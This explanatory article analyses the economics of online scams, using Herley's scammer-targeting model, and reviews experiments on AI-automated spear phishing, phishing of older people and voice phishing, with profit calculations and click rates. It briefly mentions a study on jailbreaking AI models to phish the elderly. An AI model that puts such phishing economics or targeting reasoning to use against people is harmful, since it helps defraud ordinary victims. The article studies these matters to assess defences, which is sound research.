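# Can AI Assistants That Serve Their Users Make Fraud Against Ordinary People Unprofitable?

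## Online scams, personal AI assistants and the economic question

An online scam is a fraud in which a stranger uses a message, call, advertisement or web page to persuade someone to hand over money or the means of taking it. In October 2026, CBS News' *9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam* reported on a survey by Consumer Reports and two partner organisations. The survey found that cyberattacks and scams had targeted nine in ten Americans, and that 17 per cent of consumers said they had lost money to a digital security breach.

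Artificial intelligence lets scammers write, translate and converse much more cheaply than before. It also gives ordinary people software that can read a suspicious message or payment request for them and advise them to ignore it. Scamming is a business, so the economic question is whether this protection reduces scammers' profits by more than the cheaper tools increase them.

### One scam in three steps

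*Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, sets out the sequence most scams follow: the scammer contacts the victim, engages the victim with a false story, and requests a payment. The US Federal Trade Commission's yearly report on older adults (FTC, 2025) gives a typical case. In December 2024, a window popped up on an older person's computer with a phone number for the "Microsoft Help Desk" (contact). The person rang, and the supposed help desk warned of an unauthorised transaction on their bank account and of compromised email and phones (persuasion). It then told the person to wire $49,500 to an account at another American bank (payment). The victim reported it quickly, and the FBI reached the receiving bank in time to freeze the whole sum.

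Several parties had a chance to stop this earlier. In the table, "platform" means whoever runs the browser, search engine, social network or advertising system where the scammer first appears.

| | Contact | Persuasion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom company | Block the number the victim is about to ring | Carries the call but does not hear it | Send the bank a warning signal |
| Platform | Remove the fake page or advert | Close the scammer's account, if the talk happens there | – |
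| Bank | – | – | Question, delay or refuse the transfer; freeze the receiving account |
| Victim | Ignore the pop-up | Hang up and ring Microsoft on a known number | Decline to send |
| Assistant | Flag the page as fake | Point out that the story is a familiar one | Ask what the transfer is for, or hold it |

Some of these defences already run at scale. Telecom companies in Australia reported blocking 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), and the centre passes them the call-back numbers that fake pop-ups display. In Britain, mobile networks send real-time signals to banks, and a large platform that tested shared intelligence from the banks detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts, as UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) describes. (UK Finance is the banks' trade body, and it wants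 platforms to pay more, so it has reason to stress what they could do.)

Goldstein and Moschetta, in *How AI Is fuelling global cyber fraud*, observe that banks, telecom providers, platforms and police often hold information about the same scam but cannot combine it in real time. A bank, for example, sees the payment but not the phone call that led to it. Only the victim is present from beginning to end. An assistant that could see the victim's screen, follow the call and know about the transfer would be present too, which is the main reason to expect it to add anything to existing defences.

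### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

The $49,500 wire was authorised fraud, meaning that the scammer deceived the victim into making the payment. British regulators call this authorised push payment fraud. The payment is a "push" because the payer sends the money, rather than the payee collecting it from the payer's account. In unauthorised fraud, someone else moves the victim's money without permission, for example with a stolen password or card number.

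In another FTC case, an older person received a fake email about a Norton security subscription in October 2024 and called the number in it. The scammers then took over the person's account and wired $50,000 out of it. The scam began much like the previous one and took a similar sum, but the two are very different events for the bank because this time the scammers made the transfer themselves.

Banks catch unauthorised fraud largely by checking whether the person giving the instruction is the customer. A thief may log in from an unfamiliar device or at an unusual hour. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* that in authorised fraud, the credentials, device, cookies and timing all appear legitimate. They are legitimate, because the real customer is making the payment. But the scammer has given the customer a false reason for it, and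 the bank doesn't know that reason. The bank can consider the amount and the receiving account's history, and it can question the customer, but a customer who believes the scammer will vouch for the transfer. An FTC official told Quartz (2026) that victims of impersonation scams "really think they are moving their money to protect it".

British figures are consistent with criminals moving to the kinds of fraud that banks are least able to detect. UK Finance calculated that banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. Payment Expert (2026) reported that unauthorised losses fell 5 per cent to £703.4 million that year, while authorised losses rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million. One year of data from one country cannot establish that criminals are making this shift.

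The distinction matters less for an assistant than for a bank. Many unauthorised thefts also begin with deception, as with the Norton email, and an assistant that recognises the deception can help with either kind.

### How much people lose

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI tagged $893 million of this as AI-related. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, gives a 2025 total of $15.9 billion, up from over $12 billion in 2024.

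The two figures measure different things, and they overlap. The FBI's covers businesses as well as individuals, and includes crimes that involve no scam in the ordinary sense. It includes $3.0 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive to divert a company's payments, and about $1.75 billion from breaches of personal and corporate data. Fraud of all kinds accounts for $17.7 billion of the total. The FTC counts what consumers report about fraud, online or off. Its database takes in reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two totals counts some losses twice. Bagdoyan notes that federal agencies have no common definition of a scam and therefore no single estimate of what scams cost. When the Government Accountability Office asked the FBI to identify the scams among its 2023 complaints, the bureau arrived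 at $10.55 billion in losses, out of a reported total of $12.5 billion.

Both agencies see only the losses that victims report, and most victims report nothing. The FTC has tried to account for the unreported losses by dividing reported losses by the share of victims who complain. It took that share from a study that compared customer records from nine of its own fraud cases with the complaints on file. The study found that 2.0 per cent of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7 per cent in cases where it was higher. Reported losses in 2024 came to $154 million in amounts under $1,000 and $12.6 billion in larger amounts. Dividing the first figure by 0.020 gives about $7.7 billion, and dividing the second by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The unrounded results add up to the FTC's upper estimate of $195.9 billion.

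Nearly all of that depends on applying the 6.7 per cent reporting rate to large losses. None of the nine cases behind that rate had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size make up 93 per cent of the money people reported losing. If one assumes instead that everybody who loses $10,000 or more reports it, the estimate drops to $31.3 billion. Neither assumption is believable. Someone who has lost a retirement account is surely more likely to go to the authorities than someone who has lost $60, but shame keeps some people from reporting even large losses. The sixfold gap between the estimates comes from the reporting rate for these losses, which nobody has measured. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, which falls inside the FTC's range and does little to narrow it.

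Australia offers the best comparison abroad because its National Anti-Scam Centre combines reports from five bodies and removes duplicates. For 2025, it removed A$438 million in duplicates, leaving losses of A$2.18 billion, or about US$1.5 billion by the conversion in Bernama's *Australian Scam Losses Rise 7.8 Pct in 2025* (2026). That is a little over US$50 per resident, compared with a little under $50 per American for the FTC's total of $15.9 billion. Britain's total of £1.28 billion is narrower because it covers only payment fraud that UK Finance's member firms recorded.

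### Three kinds of assistant

A user-loyal assistant is an AI system that acts for one person and puts that person's interests above those of its provider, advertisers and the other party to a deal. A bank's fraud filter may well protect the customer, but it acts for the bank. Whether any product fully meets this definition depends as much on how its provider makes money as on how well the software works.

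The products that might fill the role differ in what information they can access and what they can do. The simplest is a chatbot. The user pastes in a message or describes a call and asks whether it looks genuine. The chatbot has only the information the user gives it, and it helps only those who think to ask. The person on the phone with the "Microsoft Help Desk" had no reason to ask, because they believed they were already getting help.

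A warning system built into a phone or browser checks pages, texts or calls as they come in, without the user having to ask. It could have flagged the pop-up before the victim picked up the phone. However, it can usually monitor only one device or application. It also flags some legitimate messages, calls or payments as scams, and people who see too many of these false alarms stop reading the warnings.

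An agent uses its owner's accounts to read mail, fill in forms and make purchases, so it may see a strange email, a phone call and a new payee together. It could then hold a $49,500 wire until someone had checked the story behind it. The same access makes the agent worth attacking, because a scammer who can fool it may not need to fool its owner.

All three are on the market in December 2026. The general chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will give an opinion on a suspicious message. Google builds scam warnings into Android phones and the Chrome browser. OpenAI sells an agent that browses, sends email and buys things through the accounts its user connects, and Meta has a rival agent. The companies sell the chatbots and agents mainly for other purposes and include fraud protection.

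### The offence-defence balance

Military scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for whether the technology of their day favours the attacker or the defender. An old rule of thumb holds that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) traces the idea into computer security, where people use it to mean several different things: the incentive to attack, the money each side must spend, the damage done, and even the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn doubts that a single definition is feasible and finds no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders in cyberspace. For fraud, the useful definition is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker.

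The answer can change as both sides spend more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both models, growth in investment on both sides favours the attacker while investment is low, and the defender once it is high enough. A software attacker needs one flaw that the defender has not yet found and repaired. If both search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker's discoveries work. Once both search exhaustively, the defender has already repaired nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

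Cheap AI lets both sides do more, so fraud might follow the same pattern. But it might not, because a person who recognizes one scam can still fall for the next, whereas a software flaw, once fixed, stays fixed on every machine that installs the update. Defending against fraud would be more like fixing software if assistants warned all their users about each newly discovered scam.

Restated for individuals, the question is whether a dollar or an hour of defence removes more than a dollar's or an hour's worth of scammer profit. As a ratio:

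R = (fall in scammers' profit) ÷ (cost of the defence that caused it)

Defence has the advantage when R is above 1. The cost includes the subscription, time spent on false alarms, and delays to honest payments. The numerator is scammers' profit rather than victims' losses because profit keeps scammers in business. An assistant may save its owner thousands of dollars without reducing that profit if the scammer moves on to a neighbour.

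Whether assistants would save more than they cost depends heavily on how much people lose to fraud. As a rough calculation, suppose each of some 267 million American adults had an assistant costing $240 a year. The FTC's lower estimate of fraud losses in 2024 is about $117 per adult, and its upper estimate is about $730. At the lower estimate, the assistants would cost more than all the fraud they could prevent. At the upper estimate, they would cover their cost by preventing about a third of it. But few people would buy an assistant only to prevent fraud, and for those who already have one, the extra cost of having it watch for scams may be small.

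It is still unclear whether assistants that serve their users can keep R above 1 while scammers buy the same technology and adapt to it. It is also unclear whether the money their users save reduces scammers' profits or is taken instead from people who have no assistant.

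## How a profit-seeking scammer chooses targets

Most people who receive a scam message would never pay, and scammers plan for that. How much protecting people hurts scammers depends on how the scammers choose their targets. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, built an economic model of that choice in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012).

### The cost of pursuing the wrong people

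In a population of N people, M are viable targets, meaning that a given attack on them would yield a profit. Their density is d = M/N. The scammer makes a net gain of G from pursuing a viable target and loses C, the cost of the attack, on anyone else. Herley calls a non-viable person whom the scammer pursues a false positive.

A rich or trusting person is a viable target only if the scammer can also get the money out and keep it. The older person who wired $49,500 to the fake Microsoft help desk believed the whole story, but the FBI froze the money in time, so the scammers had wasted their effort on what Herley calls a false positive.

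Scammers cannot see who is viable, so they pursue some people of each kind. Let tp (the true positive rate) be the share of viable people they pursue, and fp (the false positive rate) the share of non-viable people they pursue. They gain G from d·tp·N people and lose C on (1−d)·fp·N people, which makes the expected return

E = (d·tp·G − (1−d)·fp·C)·N

The simplest policy is to pursue everyone, so that tp and fp both equal 1. That pays when d·G is greater than (1−d)·C, or, rearranged, when

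d > C/(G + C)

If 1 per cent of people are viable targets, attacking everybody is profitable only if the gain from each viable target is more than 99 times the cost of an attack. Attacking people at random has the same break-even point. If attacks cost nothing, a single viable target makes it profitable to attack everybody, and the cost of sending bulk email is close to zero.

### The ROC curve and the best stopping point

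A scammer can usually do better than pursuing everyone by scoring each person on observable details, such as an address, a job or the wording of a reply, and pursuing only those who score above a cutoff. At any cutoff, the scammer pursues some share of the viable people (tp) and some share of the others (fp). Plotting tp against fp for every possible cutoff gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

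The curve runs from the bottom left, where the scammer has pursued nobody, to the top right, where they have pursued everybody. If the scores were useless, it would be a straight diagonal, because the scammer would pursue viable and non-viable people at the same rate. If the scores are informative, the curve rises steeply at first and then flattens as fewer viable people remain.

The slope at any point measures how fast the scammer is adding viable people relative to non-viable ones. Going slightly further down the list adds a gain of d·N·G·Δtp and a cost of (1−d)·N·C·Δfp, where Δ means a small increase. The scammer should continue until the two are equal, which happens where

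slope = Δtp/Δfp = ((1−d)/d)·(C/G)

At that point, the last person the scammer pursues is viable with probability C/(G+C). This is the break-even condition for attacking everyone, applied to one person at a time. Some people further down the list would also have paid, but a profit-maximizing scammer leaves them alone because they would bring in less than the scammer would lose on the non-viable people there.

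### When viable targets become rarer

In Herley's main example, G is nine times C. Here is what that implies for a population of one million if C is $10 and G is $90:

| | d = 10% | d = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Viable people | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Slope at the best stopping point | 1 | 11 |
| Share of viable people pursued (tp) | 81.8% | 34% |
| Share of non-viable people pursued (fp) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
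| Victims | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| False positives | about 164,000 | about 13,000 |
| Profit | $5.7 million | $0.18 million |
| Profit from pursuing everyone | $0 | –$9.0 million |

When 10 per cent of people are viable targets, a scammer who pursues everyone just breaks even, so the whole $5.7 million profit comes from screening out poor targets. When only 1 per cent are viable, the scammer gets 24 times fewer victims and about 32 times less profit, even though the gain per victim, the cost per attempt and the scammer's skill at choosing targets are unchanged. This is because there are ten times fewer viable people to find, and the scammer can profitably pursue a much smaller share of them.

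The exact multiples depend on the curve. Herley assumes that the scores of viable and non-viable people follow two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, with viable people scoring higher on average. The paper gives the distance between the two averages as 1.18 standard deviations. This appears to be a slip for about 1.81, which reproduces the paper's results. At a distance of 1.81, a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90 per cent of the time.

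A scammer who is better at telling viable targets from other people loses much less when targets are rare. Suppose G is 100 times C and one person in 100,000 is viable, which requires a slope of about 1,000. A scammer with 90 per cent accuracy should then pursue only 0.19 per cent of the viable people, compared with 3.52 per cent at 95 per cent accuracy and 32.1 per cent at 99 per cent accuracy.

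Herley also reports much steeper falls in the number of victims than the one in the table. With G at 100 times C and 90 per cent accuracy, cutting the density from one in 100,000 to one in a million reduces the number of victims about a thousandfold. But in a population of 200 million, this means going from about four victims to practically none, so the scam made little money even at the higher density. The multiples in the table are a better guide for scams that make good money.

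Even those figures could be too high. Suppose half of all viable people carry a telltale sign, such as having paid a scammer before, and only one in a thousand non-viable people carries it. If G is nine times C, the scammer would pursue exactly the people with the sign whether the density was 10 per cent or 1 per cent, so a tenfold fall in density would also cut the number of victims tenfold. Herley assumed the shape of his curve for convenience and has no measurements of a real scammer's curve. The hope that widespread protection will make fraud collapse, rather than shrink in proportion to density, depends on that assumed shape.

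### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Attack methods differ greatly in cost. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked much less than doubles the cost, as with bulk email. An attack is non-scalable, or targeted, if each person takes separate effort, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. When rewards grow faster than costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley said when he presented the paper at a workshop, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

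Mass email reaches far more people for the same money than approaching them individually. One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and took in about $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost about $2,800. For that amount, an attacker who spent an hour on each person at the American minimum wage could have reached 386 people. To match the spammer's revenue, that attacker would have to earn about 900,000 times as much from each person approached.

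Personal attention raises the success rate by much less than that. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails (which trick people into giving up passwords) fooled 16 per cent of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72 per cent, or 4.5 times as many. Most people are therefore not worth an hour of a targeted attacker's time. The attacker needs a few people who have far more to lose than average, and some way of identifying them from outside.

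The same arithmetic explains why spammers in 2010 did not personalise their emails. The campaign earned about 0.0008 cents per email, so even if personalising had raised earnings 4.5-fold, it would have justified spending only about 0.003 cents more on each. That is too little to pay a human writer, but AI may be able to do the work for close to that amount.

Many scams combine the two kinds of attack. Herley observes in a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, that the "Nigerian" scam begins with a mass mailing and then turns into slow, individual manipulation. The fake Microsoft help desk worked similarly. A pop-up can appear on any number of screens, but someone has to talk to each person who calls. In scams like these, C is mostly the cost of the conversation.

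### Why an implausible story can pay

In the Nigerian scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for a series of payments to release it. Herley looked at a website that catalogues these emails and found that 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and a further 34 per cent named another West African country. By 2011, Google was suggesting "Nigerian scam" to people who typed "Nigeria". Scammers who can invent a corrupt official and a secret deposit box could surely set the story elsewhere, so it is odd that so few did.

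Herley argues that the scammer starts paying C only when someone replies, so he can select targets through the wording of the email. Suppose a plausible email draws 10,000 replies and 60 payments, while an outlandish one draws 500 replies and 40 payments. Each payment nets $2,000, and each fruitless correspondence costs $50 in labour. The plausible email loses $377,000. The outlandish one makes $57,000, because it gives up a third of the victims but deters nearly everyone who would have replied without paying. The scammer most needs to deter people who would believe the story for weeks and then balk at paying.

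Economists call this a separating equilibrium (Marginal Revolution, *Spam and the separating equilibrium*, 2012), in which people reveal a hidden trait by what they choose to do. Here, the most credulous people reply and the rest delete the email.

Herley did not test this explanation. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that he counted the emails people receive and had no data on which ones make money. Perhaps most Nigerian emails come from beginners copying a format that once worked, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the profits.

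Nigerian scammers may also have practical reasons to set their story in Nigeria. Some victims travel to check that the business is real, and it is easier to stage a meeting with a fake minister at home than in a country where the scammer knows nobody. The critique suggests looking for scammers elsewhere who pretend to be Nigerian, since they would have to keep up the pretence without these local advantages. It acknowledges that even this would not be conclusive, because Nigeria's oil wealth and reputation for corruption also suit the story. Scammers' financial records showing the profit from different versions of the same email would be much better evidence.

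The explanation also holds only while conversation is expensive, because a scammer with very cheap labour has no reason to put sceptics off. If software could carry on each failed correspondence for $1 instead of $50, the plausible email in the example would make about $110,000 and the outlandish one about $80,000.

### Small budgets and bad guesses

The best stopping point gives the highest profit on average, but a scammer may run out of money before earning it. Herley considers an attack that costs $20 and gains $20,000 from a viable person, where one person in 10,000 is viable. He calculates that a scammer who starts with $10,000 has a 60 per cent chance of spending it all before finding a victim.

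That figure is too high, because it is based on every target having the same one-in-a-thousand odds as the last person worth pursuing, and people higher up the list are better prospects. On the curve from the worked example, the average target's odds are about one in 410. The chance of spending the whole budget without success is then about 30 per cent, so a small operator would still have good reason to be careful.

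Being careful means pursuing only the likeliest people. If the scammer needs a success rate of at least T, then, when viable people are rare, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* gives the condition

tp/fp ≥ T/d

A scammer who wants one success in every 20 attempts, at a density of one in 10,000, needs signs that are 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. On the same curve, this requirement cuts the share of viable people worth pursuing from 36 per cent to about 1 per cent. For comparison, the article cites mammograms, which doctors have refined over decades using millions of cases. Mammograms detect about 94 per cent of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5 per cent of healthy women, so a positive result is between 14 and 15 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women.

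The scammer also has to learn which signs identify viable targets, and that takes examples of people who paid. Herley describes this as a Catch-22, because when viable targets are rare, the scammer must find many of them to learn how to find them. Guessing is also risky. Herley imagines a scammer who expects to identify viable targets with 99 per cent accuracy when the true figure is 90 per cent, and who overestimates the gain relative to the cost by a factor of five and the density of viable targets by a factor of ten. That scammer would take in nearly 7,000 times less than expected.

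These difficulties probably affect newcomers most. An organisation running thousands of conversations at once can wait out a run of bad luck and keep records of who paid.

### Many small weaknesses

So far, all viable targets have been vulnerable to the same scam. If there were just as many of them, but some would fall only for a fake prize, others only for a fake landlord, and so on, a scammer who wanted to reach them all would have to run several scams. Each would have a lower density of viable targets, so the scammer would have to be more selective in each.

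A weakness that many people share is worth much more to a scammer than different weaknesses spread among the same number of people. Herley starts from a single scam with a required slope of 11, which catches 34 per cent of viable people. If the viable people divide equally between two scams, the required slope rises to at least 22 and the scammer catches 21.3 per cent. If they divide among 20 scams, the scammer catches 1.96 per cent, about one-seventeenth as many as with one scam. Even if everybody were vulnerable to one of 10,000 different scams, the most profitable strategy might still victimise fewer than 1 per cent of them.

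This benefit of diversity depends on scammers having to search separately for victims of each scam. A telephone scammer whose prize story is failing can switch to a story about unpaid tax during the same call, so one search can cover some of the small groups together.

### Why most careless people escape harm

The same reasoning helps explain why people with bad security habits so often escape harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) cites a survey in which a fifth of users had chosen a pet's name or a significant date as a password, and nine in ten used the same password for more than one account. Yet estimates at the time suggested that fewer than 5 per cent of people had an account hijacked each year.

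Security experts often compare a person's defences to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. That is right for one attacker determined to rob one victim. An attacker of millions cannot study each of them, and so uses one method on everybody and gets the average result:

profit = (1−s)·Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N)

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would take from that person before costs, s is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the theft, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N people. Each person who takes more care lowers the sum. If the sum falls far enough, the attack becomes unprofitable and attackers abandon it, which protects careless people too.

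Florêncio and Herley consider an attack on people who use their dog's name as their bank password. They suppose that 1 per cent of people do this, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. The attack would then work on about one account in a million. If that account holds $100, an attacker must research a million people to get $100. Because the method is so simple, a hundred attackers may be trying it on the same accounts, in which case each can expect to make $1.

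This protection works less well against scams than against password guessing. The owner of the dog is safe because the attacker has no easy way to pick that person out of the million. The Nigerian email makes this easy because gullible people identify themselves by replying, and the scammer loses almost nothing when cautious people delete it. Careful people protect careless ones mainly by using up a scammer's time, and they do that only if they reply. Florêncio and Herley also exclude attackers who know their victims, such as a relative with a grudge, and those who target one particular person.

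### Scammers who learn and targets who change

Herley assumes a scammer who works alone, chooses rationally and runs a negligible risk of arrest. Real scammers can behave as if they were rational without calculating slopes, if those who waste their time go out of business and newcomers copy the ones who remain. Herley expects scammers to find the best stopping point by trial and error. The assumption that the scammer works alone matters more, since rivals who pursue the same people divide the takings and make the density of viable targets hard to judge from experience.

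In Herley's model, the scammer also decides only once whether to attack, before paying the full cost. Satyam and colleagues keep this profit-seeking scammer but let the scammer learn during the conversation. In their model, which they built to study decoys that pose as victims, the scammer gains trust, introduces the false story, asks for money, and finally discloses where to send it. After each reply, the scammer revises their belief about whether the other party is a genuine victim and decides whether to continue, probe, stall or leave.

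A scammer who can abandon a target early loses less on false positives. If nine out of ten non-viable people can be identified after a tenth of the usual effort, and the scammer never drops a viable person by mistake, the average cost of a false positive falls to 0.19 of C. In the worked example, at a density of 1 per cent, this lowers the required slope from 11 to about 2, and the scammer pursues about 69 per cent of viable people instead of 34 per cent. Herley's model, which assumes a single decision about whether to pursue each person, therefore probably overstates scammers' caution when a few questions can expose a poor prospect.

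The number of viable people also changes. A more persuasive story raises it, and a timely warning lowers it. Herley notes that people who have fallen for the Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for another that promises to recover their money. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (2025) models such changes as epidemiologists model infection, with equations in which people move between being susceptible, victims and recovered, while scammers are either active or have quit. In the model, an influx of newly vulnerable people drives the growth of scamming, and helping victims recover faster does not change the number of active scammers. These results come from equations rather than observed scams, but they suggest that a single warning campaign would not lower d for long. People become newly vulnerable all the time, through a bereavement, a job loss or a first bank account, and a defence would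 have to keep reaching them.

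## How AI changes the cost of reaching and persuading people

AI can change every term in Herley's targeting rule. When software does work that scammers used to pay people for, it lowers the attack cost, C. When it persuades people who would otherwise have refused, it raises the density of viable targets, d, and may also raise the gain, G. Researchers have tested AI on volunteers since 2023. They could not ethically take anyone's money, so they counted clicks, disclosures or small favours. Every estimate of profit therefore depends on an assumption about how often those lead to a payment.

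### The 2024 spear-phishing experiment

Spear phishing means sending a phishing email written for a particular recipient. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with human experts at spear phishing. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups.

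An ordinary phishing email drew clicks from 12 per cent of the first group, and an email written by human experts drew clicks from 54 per cent of the second. For the third group, software searched the web for public information about each person and used it to write an email without human help, and 54 per cent clicked. The software wrote the fourth group's emails in the same way, but a person could correct them before they went out, and 56 per cent clicked.

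Each group had about 25 members, so the AI and the human experts got 13 or 14 clicks each. With numbers this small, the true click rate for the fully automated emails could be anywhere from about 35 to 71 per cent. The experiment is good evidence that tailored emails get more clicks than the ordinary one, but weak evidence that AI and human experts write them equally well.

The difference in cost is much clearer. The researchers profiled four people by hand and wrote an email to each, which took about 34 minutes per person, including 23 minutes of searching and 10 of writing. The software did the same job for about four cents of computing.

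### From clicks to profit

To estimate what a scammer would earn, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phish brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one. For the fully automated emails, this gives

revenue per email = 0.538 × $136 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.72

In the model, each email takes one minute of human time and costs about five cents for computing and internet addresses to send from. A scammer can therefore send sixty emails an hour and make about $100 after those costs. The scammer also gives up an ordinary wage, which the paper sets at the Russian average of $5.47 an hour, leaving a profit of about $95 an hour. A human expert earns almost the same from each email but can write only two an hour, and so makes about $2 an hour less than in an ordinary job.

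The paper also budgets $16,120 for building the software, based on 260 hours of work at $62 an hour. With that cost included, the AI campaign breaks even once it reaches 10,213 people. The break-even point falls to 2,859 people if 7.9 per cent of clicks lead to a payment, and rises to 54,123 if only 0.6 per cent do.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Such a ratio makes sense only where the human expert makes a profit, which in the paper's table happens only at the highest conversion rate and the Russian wage. There, the expert makes about $6 an hour and the AI about $339. The paper also cites an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so badly that only strongly risk-seeking people would take it up.

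The conversion rate is the least certain number in the model. The model uses 2.35 per cent, the median share of website visitors who become customers in legitimate marketing, and nobody knows how well that fits fraud. At this rate, even the ordinary phishing email earns about 37 cents, over 40,000 times as much as an email in the bulk spam campaign that Herley cited. Spam filters and dead addresses probably explain part of the gap, since the researchers had edited their ordinary email until every mail program they tested let it through, and they sent it to people who had just signed up for a study.

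The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so its profit estimates are probably too high, as the paper acknowledges. Paying a worker the Russian wage for 32 minutes of work on each click would eliminate the AI campaign's profit.

Finally, the comparison overstates the cost of human labour at this scale by counting 30 minutes of work for every copy of the email. The experts wrote one email, about interdisciplinary research jobs, and sent it to everyone in their group. If those 30 minutes are spread over 25 people, each copy takes 72 seconds, and the human expert makes about $81 an hour, close to the AI's $95. Heiding and colleagues argue, plausibly, that one email would not suit a larger and more mixed audience, but they did not test this.

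### A field test on 7,700 people

A much larger trial has since found lower click rates and a different ranking. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. Given only an email address, their software read the top five search results for each person, wrote a short profile and composed an email. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9 per cent of recipients, whether people or AI had written them. AI-personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0 per cent, and emails personalised by hand drew clicks from 24.2 per cent.

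The AI emails cost about three cents each, but people in this study were more than twice as good as AI at writing phishing emails, whereas in 2024 the two had tied. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, had also found people ahead. Czybik and colleagues report that its GPT-4 emails reached click rates of up to 44 per cent, compared with up to 79 per cent for emails by human experts.

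Differences in setup could explain this. The 2024 software used leading commercial models and had each person's university and field from the sign-up form. Czybik and colleagues ran free models on their own computers and left out sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, so they regard 10.0 per cent as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Their human writers also tailored each email to its recipient, unlike the experts in 2024.

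The table applies the 2024 profit model to both sets of click rates, using $136 per success, a 2.35 per cent conversion rate and the Russian wage. For the field test, the costs and the allowances of one minute per AI email and 30 minutes per human one also come from the 2024 model.

| | Click rate | Human time per email | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2024 | 53.8% | 1 minute | $95 |
| Human expert, 2024, as the paper costs it | 54.2% | 30 minutes | –$2 |
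| Human expert, 2024, one email shared by 25 people | 54.2% | 72 seconds | $81 |
| AI, 2026 field test | 10.0% | 1 minute | $11 |
| Human, 2026 field test | 24.2% | 30 minutes | –$4 |

At the field-test click rate, the AI campaign makes about a ninth as much per hour and needs an audience of about 90,000 to pay for its software, up from 10,213. Emails that people write individually lose money even though more than twice as many recipients click on them. The 2024 paper's conclusion that AI makes personalised phishing profitable therefore still holds, but the profit is far smaller.

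At three cents an email, personalisation is still too expensive for bulk spam. It raised clicks about 2.6-fold in the field test, so it is worth the cost only if the generic email would have earned at least two cents. The same rise in clicks would have been worth about 0.0013 cents an email to the spam campaign that Herley cited, less than a two-thousandth of the cost of personalisation. The scammers who gain are those with a list of real, reachable people, such as a university's staff directory or a stolen customer database.

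Personal details seem to help by making recipients trust the email. In the 2024 experiment, about 40 per cent of the people who answered a follow-up survey about the AI emails said that the personalisation had made them trust the message, while nobody said so of the ordinary email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), volunteers rated AI emails written from public social media posts and found the more personalised ones less suspicious. They also gave the AI emails a higher score for realism than another group gave real phishing emails (4.17 against 3.77). The volunteers' task was to judge emails, so someone busy with a full inbox may react differently.

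### Older recipients

Fewer people clicked in a study with older recipients and less personal emails. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11 per cent) clicked, which is about 4.5 per cent of the emails, since most volunteers received more than one. The paper describes the cost of generating such emails as negligible but gives no figure.

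The test included no human-written emails, so it cannot show whether AI made the scam more effective. Reuters (2025) reported that the journalists had several dozen emails and chose the nine they thought most likely to work. For comparison, it cited the security company Proofpoint, whose clients had sent their employees millions of simulated phishing emails. The employees fell for 5.8 per cent of them. The volunteers in the Reuters test may have been warier than usual because they knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days.

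One of those who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge, so the scammer got nothing, but an experiment like this would have counted the scam as a success.

### AI on the telephone

Phone calls used to be the clearest case of a non-scalable attack. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues built a voice phishing ("vishing") system that held the whole conversation itself. It transcribed what the other person said, had a language model compose a reply, and spoke the reply in a synthetic voice.

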